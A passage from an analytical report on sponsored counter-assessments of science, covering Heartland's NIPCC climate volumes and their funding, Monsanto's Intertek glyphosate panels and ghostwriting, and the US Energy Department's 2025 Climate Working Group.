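The editors had better grounds for scepticism in 2013 than they would have today. Surface temperatures had risen slowly since 1998, an exceptionally hot year, and most models had predicted faster warming. The IPCC itself lowered the bottom of its range for climate sensitivity from 2 to 1.5°C that year. But the editors went further and wrote that warming had stopped around the end of the 20th century. The years 2015 to 2024 then became the ten warmest on record, and in 2021 the IPCC narrowed its sensitivity range to between 2.5 and 4°C.

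The editors were also too confident about the effects of warming. In a passage that WORLD quotes, they conceded that 2°C of future warming would have varied ecological effects, but wrote that "no evidence exists" that these would be harmful on balance. That claim sets aside a large literature, including work on coral reefs, which the IPCC expects to disappear almost entirely at 2°C above the pre-industrial level. The editors could have argued that longer growing seasons outweigh the damage elsewhere without denying that there is evidence of net harm.

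### The 2012 leak

Most of what is publicly known about the panel's money comes from papers written for a Heartland board meeting in January 2012, which two advocacy groups posted online on 14 February. The Heartland Institute's *2012 Proposed Budget* (2012) gives the panel $388,000 for 2011 and the same amount for 2012. The 2011 money consisted of:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Centre staff, to recruit authors, run the website and oversee the writing | $140,000 |
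| Lead authors and contributors | $140,000 |
| Singer's group, to help recruit authors and host meetings | $84,000 |
| Heartland, to raise funds, edit, publish and promote | $24,000 |

For 2012, the budget lists monthly payments of $11,600 to Idso, $5,000 to Singer and $1,667 to Carter, and smaller fees, mostly between $125 and $1,000, for about ten contributors. Singer was also to receive $1,000 a month for expenses. Idso's payments total $139,200 a year, almost exactly the amount set aside for centre staff, so they may have covered more than his own salary.

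IPCC authors receive no fee from the IPCC, though many of them draw salaries from universities or government laboratories. Payment for writing a long technical book is not improper, and $1,000 a month would not persuade many scientists to abandon their opinions. The assignment is more revealing than the payment. The Heartland Institute's *2012 Fundraising Plan* (2012), a confidential internal paper, described the series as "the most comprehensive and authoritative rebuttal" of the IPCC's reports. Heartland was already planning to raise money for the volume due in 2013, and the IPCC did not finish its report until September of that year. The panel's editors knew the IPCC's previous conclusions and could reasonably prepare to answer them. But Heartland was paying for a rebuttal of a report the IPCC had not finished, which gave the authors little freedom to conclude that the IPCC was right.

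The papers became public through deception. Peter Gleick, a water and climate scientist who led the Pacific Institute in California, admitted on 20 February that he had obtained them from Heartland "under someone else's name", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientist Peter Gleick admits he lied to get climate documents* (2012). According to the Heartland Institute (2012), the caller had posed as a board member and persuaded an employee to send the board papers to a new email address. Gleick said in a statement on HuffPost that he had been trying to check an anonymous document he had received by post.

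The two-page *Confidential Memo* (2012) on climate strategy was among the papers posted in February. Heartland called it "a total fake" and said nobody associated with the organization had written it. In June the Pacific Institute (2012) announced that a review by outside lawyers had supported Gleick's public account, and reinstated him as president. It did not release the details of the review, according to KQED's *Peter Gleick Returns to Post as Pacific Institute President* (2012). Heartland continued to call the memo a forgery, and its author remains unknown.

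The memo's errors are good reason not to rely on it. Its writer claimed that Heartland "paid a team of writers $388,000 in 2011" and had set aside another $88,000 for overheads. In the fundraising plan, $388,000 is the total and covers both about $300,000 for the scientists and $88,000 for everything else. The budget lists $289,200 in contributors' fees for 2011. The memo's writer also credited the Charles G. Koch Foundation with a gift of $200,000 in 2011. The fundraising plan shows a gift of $25,000 that year and a hoped-for $200,000 in 2012, under the code for Heartland's health-care newspaper. A careless insider might have made these mistakes, but they fit Heartland's complaint that the memo contained gross errors.

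The most quoted phrase about the panel, that Heartland sponsored it "to undermine" the IPCC's reports, comes only from this memo. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, included the phrase in a collection of Heartland's own words and later had to add a warning about the source. Critics could have quoted the fundraising plan instead, where the word "rebuttal" makes much the same point.

The budget and fundraising plan are more trustworthy. Heartland initially said it had not authenticated them and that someone might have altered them. But in the same statement it apologised to the donors whose identities the theft had revealed, which suggests the donor list was real. Carter and the blogger Anthony Watts, who was to receive money for another project, confirmed the payments or pledges to them, according to an editor's note in Scientific American's *Leaked*.

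### How much came from industry

The fundraising plan attributes the panel's income to two gifts a year from two foundations that wanted to remain anonymous. It also lists a $194,000 pledge for the panel in 2012 from someone it calls the Anonymous Donor. That is exactly half of $388,000, so he may have been behind one of the two foundations. He gave Heartland $13.3 million from 2007 to 2011, including $8.6 million for its work on global warming.

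The donor in the leaked plan may have had no connection with fossil fuels. In 2022 a former adviser to Barre Seid, a Chicago electronics manufacturer with libertarian views whose products included surge protectors, told ProPublica that Seid had long been Heartland's "major patron". ProPublica did not link Seid to the panel or identify him as the donor in the plan. If he was that donor, the panel's largest known supporter was an electronics manufacturer who disliked regulation and what he considered junk science.

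Fossil fuel companies funded the organisations behind the panel. *The Heartland Institute*, a critical profile of the think tank, cites Greenpeace's figure of $676,500 in gifts from ExxonMobil to Heartland since 1998. DeSmog's *Science and Environmental Policy Project (SEPP)* reports that ExxonMobil gave $20,000 to Singer's group. The leaked plan lists Murray Energy, a coal company, among the larger donors, with a $100,000 gift in 2010 under the code for Heartland's environment and climate newspaper. Marathon Petroleum gave $2,500 that year. The plan lists no gift from ExxonMobil in 2010 or 2011 and does not assign any named donor's money to the panel.

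Industry therefore paid some of the sponsors' bills, but it has not been shown to have paid for the volumes. A think tank can move money between projects, so an oil company's general grant might have helped fund them indirectly. Heartland's donors also had other reasons to give. The same plan lists insurers, drug companies and two tobacco companies. Heartland had worked with Philip Morris in the 1990s to question the evidence on second-hand smoke, and a Philip Morris manager sat on its board from 1996 to 2008. Outsiders cannot determine whether industry paid for the volumes because Heartland promises anonymity to many donors. It announced in 2006 that it would stop publishing its funding sources, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What is the Heartland Institute?*.

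### A comparison of the language

Few readers can judge a thousand pages of climate science, but they notice whether the authors sound cautious. In *The language of denial*, Medimorec and Pennycook (2015) compared the wording of the two physical science reports of 2013. They removed the references, figures and captions, which left more than 995,000 words, and ran the text through software that counts types of words and measures sentence structure.

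The IPCC text contained 2.11 tentative words, such as "possible" and "might", per hundred, compared with 1.72 in the NIPCC text. The NIPCC text contained more emotional words, 2.71 per hundred compared with 2.49. It mentioned the IPCC 515 times, and the rate of emotional words rose to 3.02 around those mentions. It was also less formal, with fewer nouns and simpler sentences. To gauge the size of these differences, Medimorec and Pennycook compared several of them with the differences between science textbooks for successive school grades, and found that most of those they compared were at least as large.

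These figures are evidence against the sceptics' frequent charge that the IPCC is alarmist, at least in its prose. They are weaker evidence about the science. Some of the IPCC's caution may come from the written guidance it gives its authors on how to express uncertainty, and a rebuttal will sound more combative than a survey. Medimorec and Pennycook acknowledged that a less formal report could be the more accurate one, but still concluded that the NIPCC's style was a reason to be sceptical of its arguments. That conclusion is stronger than word counts can support. They also cite an earlier comparison by Jankó and colleagues, who found that the IPCC's 2007 report and the NIPCC's 2009 report had the same journals as their most important sources. The two groups' disagreement therefore comes from which articles they selected and how they interpreted them.

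### The Environmental Protection Agency

The 2009 volume came out during the 60-day comment period on the EPA's proposed endangerment finding. In eleven of the submissions the agency lists, commenters asked it to rely on the volume instead of the IPCC's reports. The comment period was the panel's best chance of official standing, because the agency had to answer significant comments in writing.

The EPA refused on procedural grounds. On the panel's website, agency staff found only that the volume had "two co-authors" and "35 contributors and reviewers" from 14 countries.

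The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) answered the main scientific arguments in the NIPCC report but gave less weight to work that had not been peer-reviewed, as it did with all the literature that commenters submitted. Its replies to all the comments filled eleven volumes. The agency made some changes to the document supporting its endangerment finding in response to the public, but found nothing that significantly altered its understanding of how greenhouse gases affect the climate or endanger people.

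Some commenters made a fairer complaint about the agency's own review. The twelve federal scientists who checked its summary of the evidence had worked on the IPCC's or the US government's reports, so they were partly checking a summary of their own work. The agency replied that the reviewers only had to confirm that the summary was accurate. That answer is sensible for such a narrow task, but it means their approval added little independent support for the underlying science.

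The Environmental Protection Agency adopted the endangerment finding in December 2009. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2012, along with the agency's decision to rely on the major assessments. The NIPCC volume gave opponents a large document to cite and added to the agency's work, but it did not change the outcome. When the government proposed to repeal the finding in 2025, it drew on the work of its own panel.

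### The Chinese translation

In 2013 an information centre belonging to the Chinese Academy of Sciences published an abridged translation of the 2009 and 2011 volumes, and on 15 June the panel's lead authors presented their conclusions at a workshop in Beijing. Heartland announced that the academy had published its research. This was a major opportunity for a group with no official backing, because the academy is China's leading scientific institution and few would suspect it of sympathy with American libertarians.

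The academy called any claim of endorsement "completely false". The translators had worked unofficially, to encourage discussion of different views, and had written in their preface that they did not necessarily share the panel's opinions. The academy demanded a retraction and threatened legal action. Heartland's president, Joseph Bast, then acknowledged that the academy did not endorse the panel's views and apologised to anyone who had been confused.

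The translation may have made the panel's arguments more accessible to Chinese readers, but there is no sign that it affected policy. In a joint announcement with the United States in November 2014, China said it intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. Heartland received a few days of favourable publicity before the institution whose name had made the translation newsworthy issued a public denial.

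### Television and schools

Audiences that did not ask how the panel worked were more receptive to Heartland. *Heartland Institute's Smoke And Mirrors Attempt To Debunk Consensus Science* (Theel 2014), an article for the liberal media watchdog Media Matters, reports that Fox News presented the new volume in April 2014 as having "debunked" the IPCC. Bast told viewers that "we can't trust what appears in our most prestigious journals anymore". This was an odd defence of the series, because its editors advertised the thousands of peer-reviewed articles they had quoted.

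Heartland had been targeting teachers for years. In its 2012 fundraising plan, it complained that they were "heavily biased toward the alarmist perspective" and proposed lessons teaching that human influence on the climate was "a major scientific controversy". Heartland also sent many American teachers a memo about one of the panel's reports, according to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics.

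In its largest mailing, between March and June 2017, Heartland sent 300,000 copies of a short book, *Why Scientists Disagree About Global Warming*, to science teachers in American schools and colleges. Idso, Carter and Singer had first published it in 2015 under the panel's name. They argued that no survey had shown a scientific consensus on the most important questions about climate change. This argument was more practical for a mailing than the thousand-page volumes, because a teacher who believes that scientists are divided has a reason to present both sides without having to master either.

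Scientists who reviewed the book for a fact-checking website gave it a failing grade, and three senior Democrats in the House of Representatives urged teachers to throw it away. Nobody appears to have measured how many teachers read the book or changed their lessons because of it. The 300,000 copies are evidence of how much Heartland was willing to spend, and many were probably discarded unread. If even a small share were used, the book would have reached several thousand classrooms, where teachers had no agency staff to check how the panel had chosen its authors.

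## Monsanto's expert panels on glyphosate

In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC assessed whether glyphosate can cause cancer at some dose (hazard), not how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive (risk).

Monsanto, which had sold glyphosate as Roundup since 1974, responded by paying for five papers. They came out in September 2016, and the journal Critical Reviews in Toxicology (2018) lists them under the title "An Independent Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Glyphosate". The papers acknowledged Monsanto's funding, but their authors also declared that nobody at the company had reviewed the manuscripts. Emails released in lawsuits later proved this false. Regulators in the United States and Europe had also judged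 glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer, so the false declaration does not settle whether the authors were wrong about it.

### Who sat on the panels

Monsanto hired Intertek, a scientific consultancy, to assemble experts in the four areas that IARC considered: exposure, human studies, animal experiments and the biological mechanisms of cancer. The overview paper, *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (Sorahan, Williams and colleagues, 2016), states that Intertek chose fifteen scientists for their expertise and standing, including their "familiarity with regulatory authorities". Ashley Roberts, a senior vice-president at Intertek, organised the panels and became the sixteenth author. The exposure panel had a single member, Keith Solomon. The panels met for two days in August 2015.

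A careful reader of the original paper could see that most of its authors had worked for the industry. Eight had been consultants to Monsanto, and two more, John Acquavella and Larry Kier, were former employees. Another two had consulted in lawsuits involving Monsanto or Bayer, the German company that bought Monsanto in 2018. Only four, including Roberts, reported no earlier connection. Tom Sorahan, an epidemiologist, had attended IARC's meeting as an observer for Monsanto.

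### The case against IARC

The panels used the distinction between hazard and risk but did not rely on it. They estimated that the general public's exposure to glyphosate was at most a thousandth of the EPA's daily limit. They also denied any cancer hazard, and attributed their disagreement with IARC to the choice and interpretation of data.

Seven studies had examined glyphosate and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. The panel relied on one of them, the Agricultural Health Study, which asked more than 50,000 pesticide users about their habits and then tracked who fell ill. The other six compared people who already had the disease with people who did not. Such studies are open to recall bias, because patients may search their memories harder for a cause. Preferring the larger study was therefore reasonable, and its evidence did not come from Monsanto's allies. Aaron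 Blair, who co-wrote it, had chaired the IARC working group. He testified that the study had shown no association but that the evidence as a whole did, according to the California Court of Appeal's summary in *Pilliod v. Monsanto Company* (2021).

In the animal experiments, the panels attributed the extra tumours to chance and to inconsistent results. Researchers who check many kinds of tumour in many groups of animals will find some increases by chance. The panels cited estimates that between 7 and 10 per cent of such experiments produce a false positive. However, a critical review, *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment*, reports more tumours in treated animals in seven of twelve studies. At a 10 per cent rate, chance would produce about one such result. The comparison is rough because the estimates and the review may define a positive result differently, but a reader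 would want that difference resolved before accepting chance as the explanation.

The panels also considered unpublished company studies, which IARC's rules exclude unless the data are publicly available. These studies gave the panels more evidence than IARC had, and regulators had already seen some of it. Relying on unpublished data also made the panels' conclusions harder for other scientists to check.

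### What the emails revealed

In the original declaration of interest, the authors stated that the panellists were consultants to Intertek and "were not directly contacted by the Monsanto Company". They added that no Monsanto employee or attorney had reviewed any of the manuscripts before submission.

Before the panels met, Intertek had reason to know that the first statement was wrong. In emails from the summer of 2015, Pamela Gray of Intertek told Acquavella that he didn't need to sign Intertek's agreements if his contract was with Monsanto (Gray and Acquavella, 2015, *Monsanto Emails about Intertek Agreements with Subcontractors*). Acquavella then billed Monsanto $20,700 that August for his work on the epidemiology panel, according to *Monsanto Papers*, an index of the documents by the plaintiffs' law firm Wisner Baum.

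That November, Acquavella complained to a Monsanto executive about "deceptive authorship" and wrote, "We call that ghost writing and it is unethical." A news report reposted by GMWatch, a site critical of genetically modified crops, quotes both phrases along with Monsanto's reply that the matter was a misunderstanding. Acquavella was objecting to being concealed as a contributor, under a plan to leave his name off a conference poster because he had once worked for the company. The published papers did name him and disclose his old job, though critics often cite the email as proof that Monsanto wrote them.

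Emails from February 2016 are better evidence of company editing. Acquavella told Roberts that the epidemiologists would not put their names to an overview containing "inflammatory" comments about IARC, and that he had removed most of them. Roberts forwarded the message to William Heydens, who worked on product safety at Monsanto. Heydens (2016) replied the next day, in an email headed *RE: summary article*, that he had gone through the whole document and marked "what I think should stay, what can go". He had also drafted a response to a complaint that the toxicologists were misusing Hill's criteria, a standard set of tests for deciding whether an association is causal.

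These messages support part of the panels' defence, because the epidemiologists were willing to refuse authorship and so were not simply signing whatever Monsanto wanted. But when the authors disagreed about the text, Roberts took the disagreement to the company.

A month later, Roberts emailed Heydens a draft declaration of interest to check (Roberts, 2016). It stated that neither Monsanto nor any attorney had reviewed the manuscripts. Heydens asked to keep one phrase and later approved a sentence about litigation, warning that lawyers might yet recruit some of the experts. He did not correct the statement about Monsanto, although he had just edited the overview himself. Roberts, who had sent him the overview, also knew this, and it is hard to see how both men could have overlooked the error.

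Roger McClellan, the editor of Critical Reviews in Toxicology, began an investigation after receiving two requests to retract the papers. It ended in August 2018 with a decision to publish corrections and an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers that stops short of retraction. The warning appeared on 26 September and covered all five papers. By then, the journal had received agreed corrections for only three of them, and no "adequate explanation" of why the authors had not been open from the start.

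In the correction to their paper, *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate*, Williams, Aardema and their fourteen co-authors admitted that Heydens had reviewed both a preliminary draft and the final manuscript. They also disclosed that Monsanto had paid Acquavella and Kier under existing contracts. Kier had been hired to support the genotoxicity panel, which assessed damage to DNA, and its members made him a co-author only after the final draft was written. The group apologised but maintained that the conclusions were theirs alone. They said Heydens "suggested wording changes" and did not comment on the panel's opinions. This understates his role, since he had drafted text about how to judge causation, but nothing in the email suggests that he changed the conclusions.

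### The review of 2000

Monsanto's part in an older paper may have been larger. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans under normal use. Campaigners who welcomed its retraction and toxicologists who want it reinstated both call it a landmark. It also helped to support the Intertek papers. Williams was the lead author of the 2016 overview, which listed the 2000 review among earlier assessments by "scientists and regulatory authorities worldwide". Munro had worked for Cantox, the consultancy that later became Intertek. The overview disclosed these links at the end, but a reader who only counted the earlier assessments would have taken the 2000 review for independent support.

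In 2015 Heydens suggested that Monsanto could save money on a new paper by "us doing the writing", while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". KQED reports that he said the company had handled the earlier paper the same way. The published review acknowledged Monsanto's help in assembling data but named no employee as an author.

Hidden authorship of this kind, usually called ghostwriting, can mislead even readers who know that a company funded a review. They may still assume that the named scientists chose the arguments and would have changed them if the evidence had pointed the other way. If the company's staff wrote the text, that assumption is false, and the company can cite its own opinion as though it came from somebody else.

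The journal retracted the review in November 2025, according to ScienceAlert. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* quotes the journal's co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, who explained that the review had based its conclusions about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and had ignored other long-term studies that existed at the time. The campaign group states that Monsanto employees ghostwrote the paper. The retraction notice, as excerpted by the food politics writer Nestle (2026), is less definite. It cites a "lack of clarity" about which parts the employees wrote and says that the authors "may have received" undisclosed payment.

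In July 2026 more than 60 scientists asked for the retraction to be reversed. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that later reviewers had all the data, including the missing studies, and reached similar conclusions. They say other companies owned those studies, which may explain why Williams, Kroes and Munro did not use them in 2000. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of ignoring evidence, but it does not answer the complaint about authorship, since a paper can reach the right conclusion and still mislead readers about who wrote it.

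Some of the signatories were already involved in the dispute. Borgert and colleagues include three members of the Intertek panels and McClellan, who had edited the journal that published the panels' work. Another is Gio Gori, apparently the same man who had offered to draft the tobacco industry's white paper on second-hand smoke. Two of the later reviews they rely on also had links to Monsanto: the Intertek overview and a 2015 review with a Monsanto employee among its four authors. Their argument therefore depends mainly on the regulators' assessments.

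### Why glyphosate is harder to judge than tobacco

In 2003 Donna Farmer, a Monsanto toxicologist, wrote in an email that the company could not say Roundup was not a carcinogen, because it had not done the necessary tests on the full product. She thought it could make that claim about glyphosate itself. The email is evidence of a gap in testing that Monsanto had chosen not to fill, since it never ran a long-term cancer study in animals on the formulations it sold in the United States. It does not show that she believed Roundup caused cancer. The evidence about what Monsanto knew therefore differs from the evidence about cigarette companies, which privately recognised a danger that they denied in public.

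The EPA assesses glyphosate alone, while IARC also considered the products people use. The difference matters because Roundup also contains a surfactant, a chemical that helps glyphosate pass through the waxy surface of a leaf and through skin. In principle, the EPA could be right about glyphosate even if IARC is right about the products.

Official opinion was also divided. The EPA called glyphosate a possible human carcinogen in 1985, then reversed itself in 1991 after a new study in rats. In 2016 its pesticide office judged the chemical "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at relevant doses, but said the human studies could not settle whether it was linked to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Independent scientists who reviewed that assessment at the agency's request found that the EPA had departed from its own guidelines in several ways. Some agreed with the conclusion, while others preferred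 "suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential". The EPA kept its position, and in 2022 a federal appeals court set aside its 2020 decision on glyphosate.

Christopher Portier, a leading witness against Monsanto, had taken part in the IARC review as an invited specialist. He testified in the Pilliod case that he was 90 to 95 per cent sure Roundup caused lymphoma. He found the animal evidence very strong but wanted one or two more good studies in humans.

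The panels' conclusion was at least defensible, and the false declaration is no reason to reject it. But because of that declaration, the panels' agreement should be given very little weight, and the conclusion should be judged on the other evidence. This includes a large cohort study that found no clear association, smaller studies that found one, disputed animal results, and the judgement of several regulators.

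### How far the regulators relied on the industry

Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union reached the same view as the EPA without relying on the Intertek papers. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) completed its assessment in October 2015, almost a year before the papers were published, and the EPA had reached its basic conclusion nine years before the 2000 review.

Company-linked work also entered the European process by another route. *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment* reports that EFSA asked Germany, the lead evaluator, for an updated review of the scientific literature. The German risk assessment institute found the number of industry papers overwhelming and supplied an amended version of a review by the industry's Glyphosate Task Force. EFSA also let industry representatives, but not campaign groups, see its final evaluation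 in advance. The paper claims the representatives appear to have changed some conclusions, whereas EFSA said such changes were normally limited to factual errors and typing mistakes. This account is hostile, but borrowing the applicant's literature review is a serious weakness even if every later correction was harmless. It also means the German and European verdicts should not count as two separate opinions.

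KQED describes friendly contact between Monsanto and Jess Rowland, a senior US EPA official, who telephoned the company in April 2015 when another federal agency was apparently considering its own study of glyphosate. The call is weak evidence that the EPA changed its scientific judgement.

All these regulators depend to some extent on experiments that manufacturers pay for, because the law requires companies to provide safety data. Monsanto's original application relied partly on animal studies by a contract laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, that later turned out to be invalid, and the company had to repeat them. The later studies deserve more trust because they followed official guidelines and several companies produced their own. But regulators in five places who read many of the same company studies provide less independent confirmation than five separate investigations would. *Facts and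 Fallacies in the Debate on Glyphosate Toxicity* (Mesnage and Antoniou, 2017) found a split among published reviews as well, with consultants and employees of the manufacturers judging glyphosate safe below the legal limits and academics independent of the industry reporting toxic effects.

### Effects on regulation and in court

Regulators mostly agreed with Monsanto already, so the panels had little need to persuade them. California was an exception, and the panels did not prevent it from listing glyphosate as a cause of cancer under state law because of IARC's decision. In February 2026, by contrast, President Trump told the agriculture secretary to encourage the production and use of glyphosate-based weedkillers, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). The order contributed to a rift between Trump and some of his own health campaigners,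 according to NPR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026).

Plaintiffs suing Monsanto used its dealings with scientists against it, introducing the emails between Heydens and Roberts as trial exhibits. The first major verdict went to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Justice Humes's opinion in *Johnson v. Monsanto Co.* upheld the verdict on appeal in 2020 but reduced the damages. In 2019 another California jury awarded Alberta and Alva Pilliod, a married couple with the same disease, $1 billion each in punitive damages. The trial judge cut their total awards to about $56 million and $31 million, but she found clear and convincing evidence of "continuous efforts to impede, discourage, or distort the scientific inquiry about glyphosate". The California Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in 2021. Neither verdict is a scientific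 finding that Roundup causes cancer. Jurors decide whether one side has proved its case on the testimony they hear, and in the Pilliod trial both sides had well-qualified experts.

Monsanto then won a U.S. Supreme Court case that did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. John Durnell, a Missouri man who had used Roundup for about 20 years, had won more than $1 million from a jury because the label carried no cancer warning. On 25 June 2026, in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, seven of the nine justices ruled against him. The EPA had approved the label without a warning, and federal law bars states from imposing label requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Because the ruling relied on the EPA's authority over the label, the agency's assessment now protects the company from lawsuits like his, even if a jury would find that assessment wrong.

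High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label* (2026) reports that Bayer expects the ruling to end claims based on missing warnings, which the company says make up the vast majority of the litigation. States can still ban the product, and anyone can petition the EPA to change the label. In her dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that lawsuits like Durnell's have an "information-forcing effect" on manufacturers. The Roundup lawsuits had this effect in the case of the Intertek papers, where discovery produced emails proving that Monsanto had edited the overview, something the journal's nine anonymous reviewers had missed.

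## The US Energy Department's Climate Working Group, 2025–2026

A government commissioned this panel, whereas the sponsors in the other five cases were companies, trade associations or a think tank. In the spring of 2025 Chris Wright, President Trump's energy secretary, asked five sceptical experts to review climate science, and his department published their counter-assessment in July. The department did not follow the published rules for such panels, as a court later declared.

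Having a public sponsor also made the panel easier to investigate. The tobacco council's files took decades to become public, but emails that officials sent the working group in April 2025 were public by January 2026.

### Five authors and eight weeks

John Christy and Roy Spencer, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, are known for their satellite temperature record. Judith Curry is a climatologist who used to teach at Georgia Tech, and Ross McKitrick is an economist at the University of Guelph in Canada. Steven Koonin, a physicist, was an under-secretary in the Energy Department under President Obama.

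Koonin had been chief scientist at BP, and Wright had run Liberty Energy, an oilfield services company. These past jobs are not evidence that an oil company paid for the report or influenced it.

According to the Wikipedia article *Steven E. Koonin*, Koonin worked on a similar plan in 2019, when he helped recruit people for a proposed White House committee that would conduct an "adversarial" review of climate science. The first Trump administration dropped the committee in favour of an initiative that would not have to disclose as much as a formal advisory committee.

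According to *Impacts of Carbon Dioxide Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, a late draft of the report by Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025), Wright assembled the group in late March to write about climate science relevant to energy policy, particularly whether carbon dioxide emissions endanger the American public. The group started in early April with a deadline of 28 May. Its members agreed to do the work on the condition that no official would edit the text, and they wrote that the government had kept to this condition.

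The group had only eight weeks, so it limited itself to topics that had a serious literature but that recent assessments had, in its view, played down or left out. This approach is sensible for a supplement to the official assessments, but it is a poor way to judge whether emissions are dangerous because it excludes evidence of harm that those assessments had already covered properly.

The department released the report on 29 July 2025, the day the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that this endangerment finding obliged the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles. In a blog post that day, *The DOE Scientific Report Underpinning the EPA's Decision*, Spencer (2025) described the report as "providing the scientific basis" for the EPA's proposal.

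### The authors' case

The five authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the climate. They put the warming from doubling carbon dioxide at 1.8 to 2.7°C, based on estimates from data rather than climate models. The top of that range overlaps with the IPCC's, so they were much closer to mainstream science than Heartland's panel was.

They argued that most climate models project too much warming and that scenarios of future emissions have been too high. They also wrote that American tide gauges show no obvious acceleration in sea level rise and that the sun's part in recent warming "might be underestimated". *Climate* (2025), the Department of Energy's web page on the report, highlights its conclusions that warming appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed and that American policies will have "undetectably small" direct effects on the global climate.

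In his foreword, Wright argued that media coverage had left many people with an exaggerated view of climate change. He called the authors a "diverse team of independent experts" and said he had not controlled their conclusions. Their disciplines were fairly diverse, but Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), two advocacy groups that sued over the panel, complained that no member agreed with the scientific consensus on the effects of climate change. Wright also wrote that he had talked to the authors before he chose them, so he already had a good idea of their views.

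The department invited public comments until 2 September. On that day more than 85 scientists published a long reply, coordinated by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University. Kopp told The Guardian that scientists had organised it themselves in less than a month, once it was clear that the department would not arrange a peer review. In the summary of *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, Dessler and Kopp (2025) argued that the evidence of danger had grown stronger since 2009 and that the working group's five authors had failed to reflect this. In *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, Curry (2025) complained of "whining and posturing" by climate scientists and professional societies, and wrote that there had been very little serious and constructive criticism.

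On 17 September the National Academies, which Congress created to give the government independent scientific advice, published their own review, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025). The review concluded that the 2009 finding "has stood the test of time" and that the evidence of harm was "beyond scientific dispute". It also stated that no known natural cause, including the sun, can explain the observed changes. The academies had started the study in response to the EPA's proposal and finished it within seven weeks. The working group took longer, so haste alone cannot explain why the two reached such different conclusions.

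### Extreme weather

In the July draft, the authors wrote that most kinds of extreme weather show no long-term trend. They added that historical data do not support claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts have become more frequent or intense. On its page for the published report, the department limits the second claim to American data, which makes it easier to defend.

The National Academies' committee reported more hot extremes, more extreme single-day rainfall, fewer cold extremes and more severe wildfires. Its summary does not list hurricanes, tornadoes or floods among the observed trends. The committee and the Climate Working Group disagree less about those hazards than the publicity suggested.

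The absence of a visible trend in rare events is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Fewer than two hurricanes a year strike the US mainland on average, so chance could hide a substantial increase for decades. Heat and heavy rain are better tests because they are more common and have a simple physical link to warming, since warmer air holds more water vapour. The draft discussed both in its body, but its summary named four hazards with no clear trend and left out the two with the best evidence of one, so a minister or judge who read only the summary would have missed the most important evidence.

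One section of the draft is headed "Temperatures in the U.S. are becoming less extreme". This can be true even if heat is getting worse, because the range narrows when cold extremes decline faster than hot ones increase. Fewer cold spells are a benefit, but the narrower range does not help people exposed to more dangerous heat, and the EPA had to consider their health too.

### Crops

The working group also wrote that carbon dioxide directly helps plants grow, "greening" the planet and raising farm productivity. The direct effect on plant growth is well established, because plants use carbon dioxide in photosynthesis. The Global Climate Coalition had selectively cited the same benefit in 1997.

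The National Academies committee found that changes in temperature and rainfall extremes are already harming American crops and livestock, even though technology and other changes have increased production. It pointed to the effects of heat and extreme rainfall on yields in the south-east and to worsening drought in the west.

Harvests have grown partly because farmers have better seeds, fertiliser and machinery than they did fifty years ago, so the effect of climate change has to be measured against what they would have harvested without it. The benefit of extra carbon dioxide also depends on the crop. Wheat and soybeans respond well, but maize, the largest American crop, gains little except in dry conditions. The working group was right to count the benefit, and its draft includes a section on the loss of nutrients in crops grown with more carbon dioxide. But a judgement about public health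 and welfare also has to cover heat, smoke, coasts and disease.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has often criticised climate assessments, commended the scientists for replying quickly, but argued in *Science is Not Team Sport* that the "red team" and "blue team" reports together showed how not to assess science. His criticism has some merit because Dessler and Kopp's contributors were self-organised and no rule required them to include an opponent. The National Academies' report is harder to dismiss on this ground. Carbon Brief asked dozens of climate scientists to check the Climate Working Group's report and counted at least 100 false or misleading statements. That count is less useful than either reply for judging the report's conclusions because it gives small and serious errors equal weight.

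### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to stop officials from taking advice in private from a narrow group of outsiders. The Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Plaintiffs' Brief on Remedies* (2026) lists the Act's requirements. An agency setting up an advisory committee must announce it in the Federal Register, file a charter and explain why it needs the committee. It must search widely for members and choose a fair balance of viewpoints. It must also protect the members from improper influence by special interests or by the official who appoints them, and open the committee's meetings and records to the public.

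The two groups sued the Energy Department, the EPA and the working group on 12 August 2025. Wright dissolved the working group on 3 September. According to Axios' *Battles aren't ending over DOE's contrarian climate science* (2025), he told its members that their report had brought "much-needed debate" and that he could end the working group without undermining that goal. The next day, government lawyers argued that the case no longer mattered because the working group no longer existed. They also claimed it was exempt from the law because it had met only to exchange facts or information with officials.

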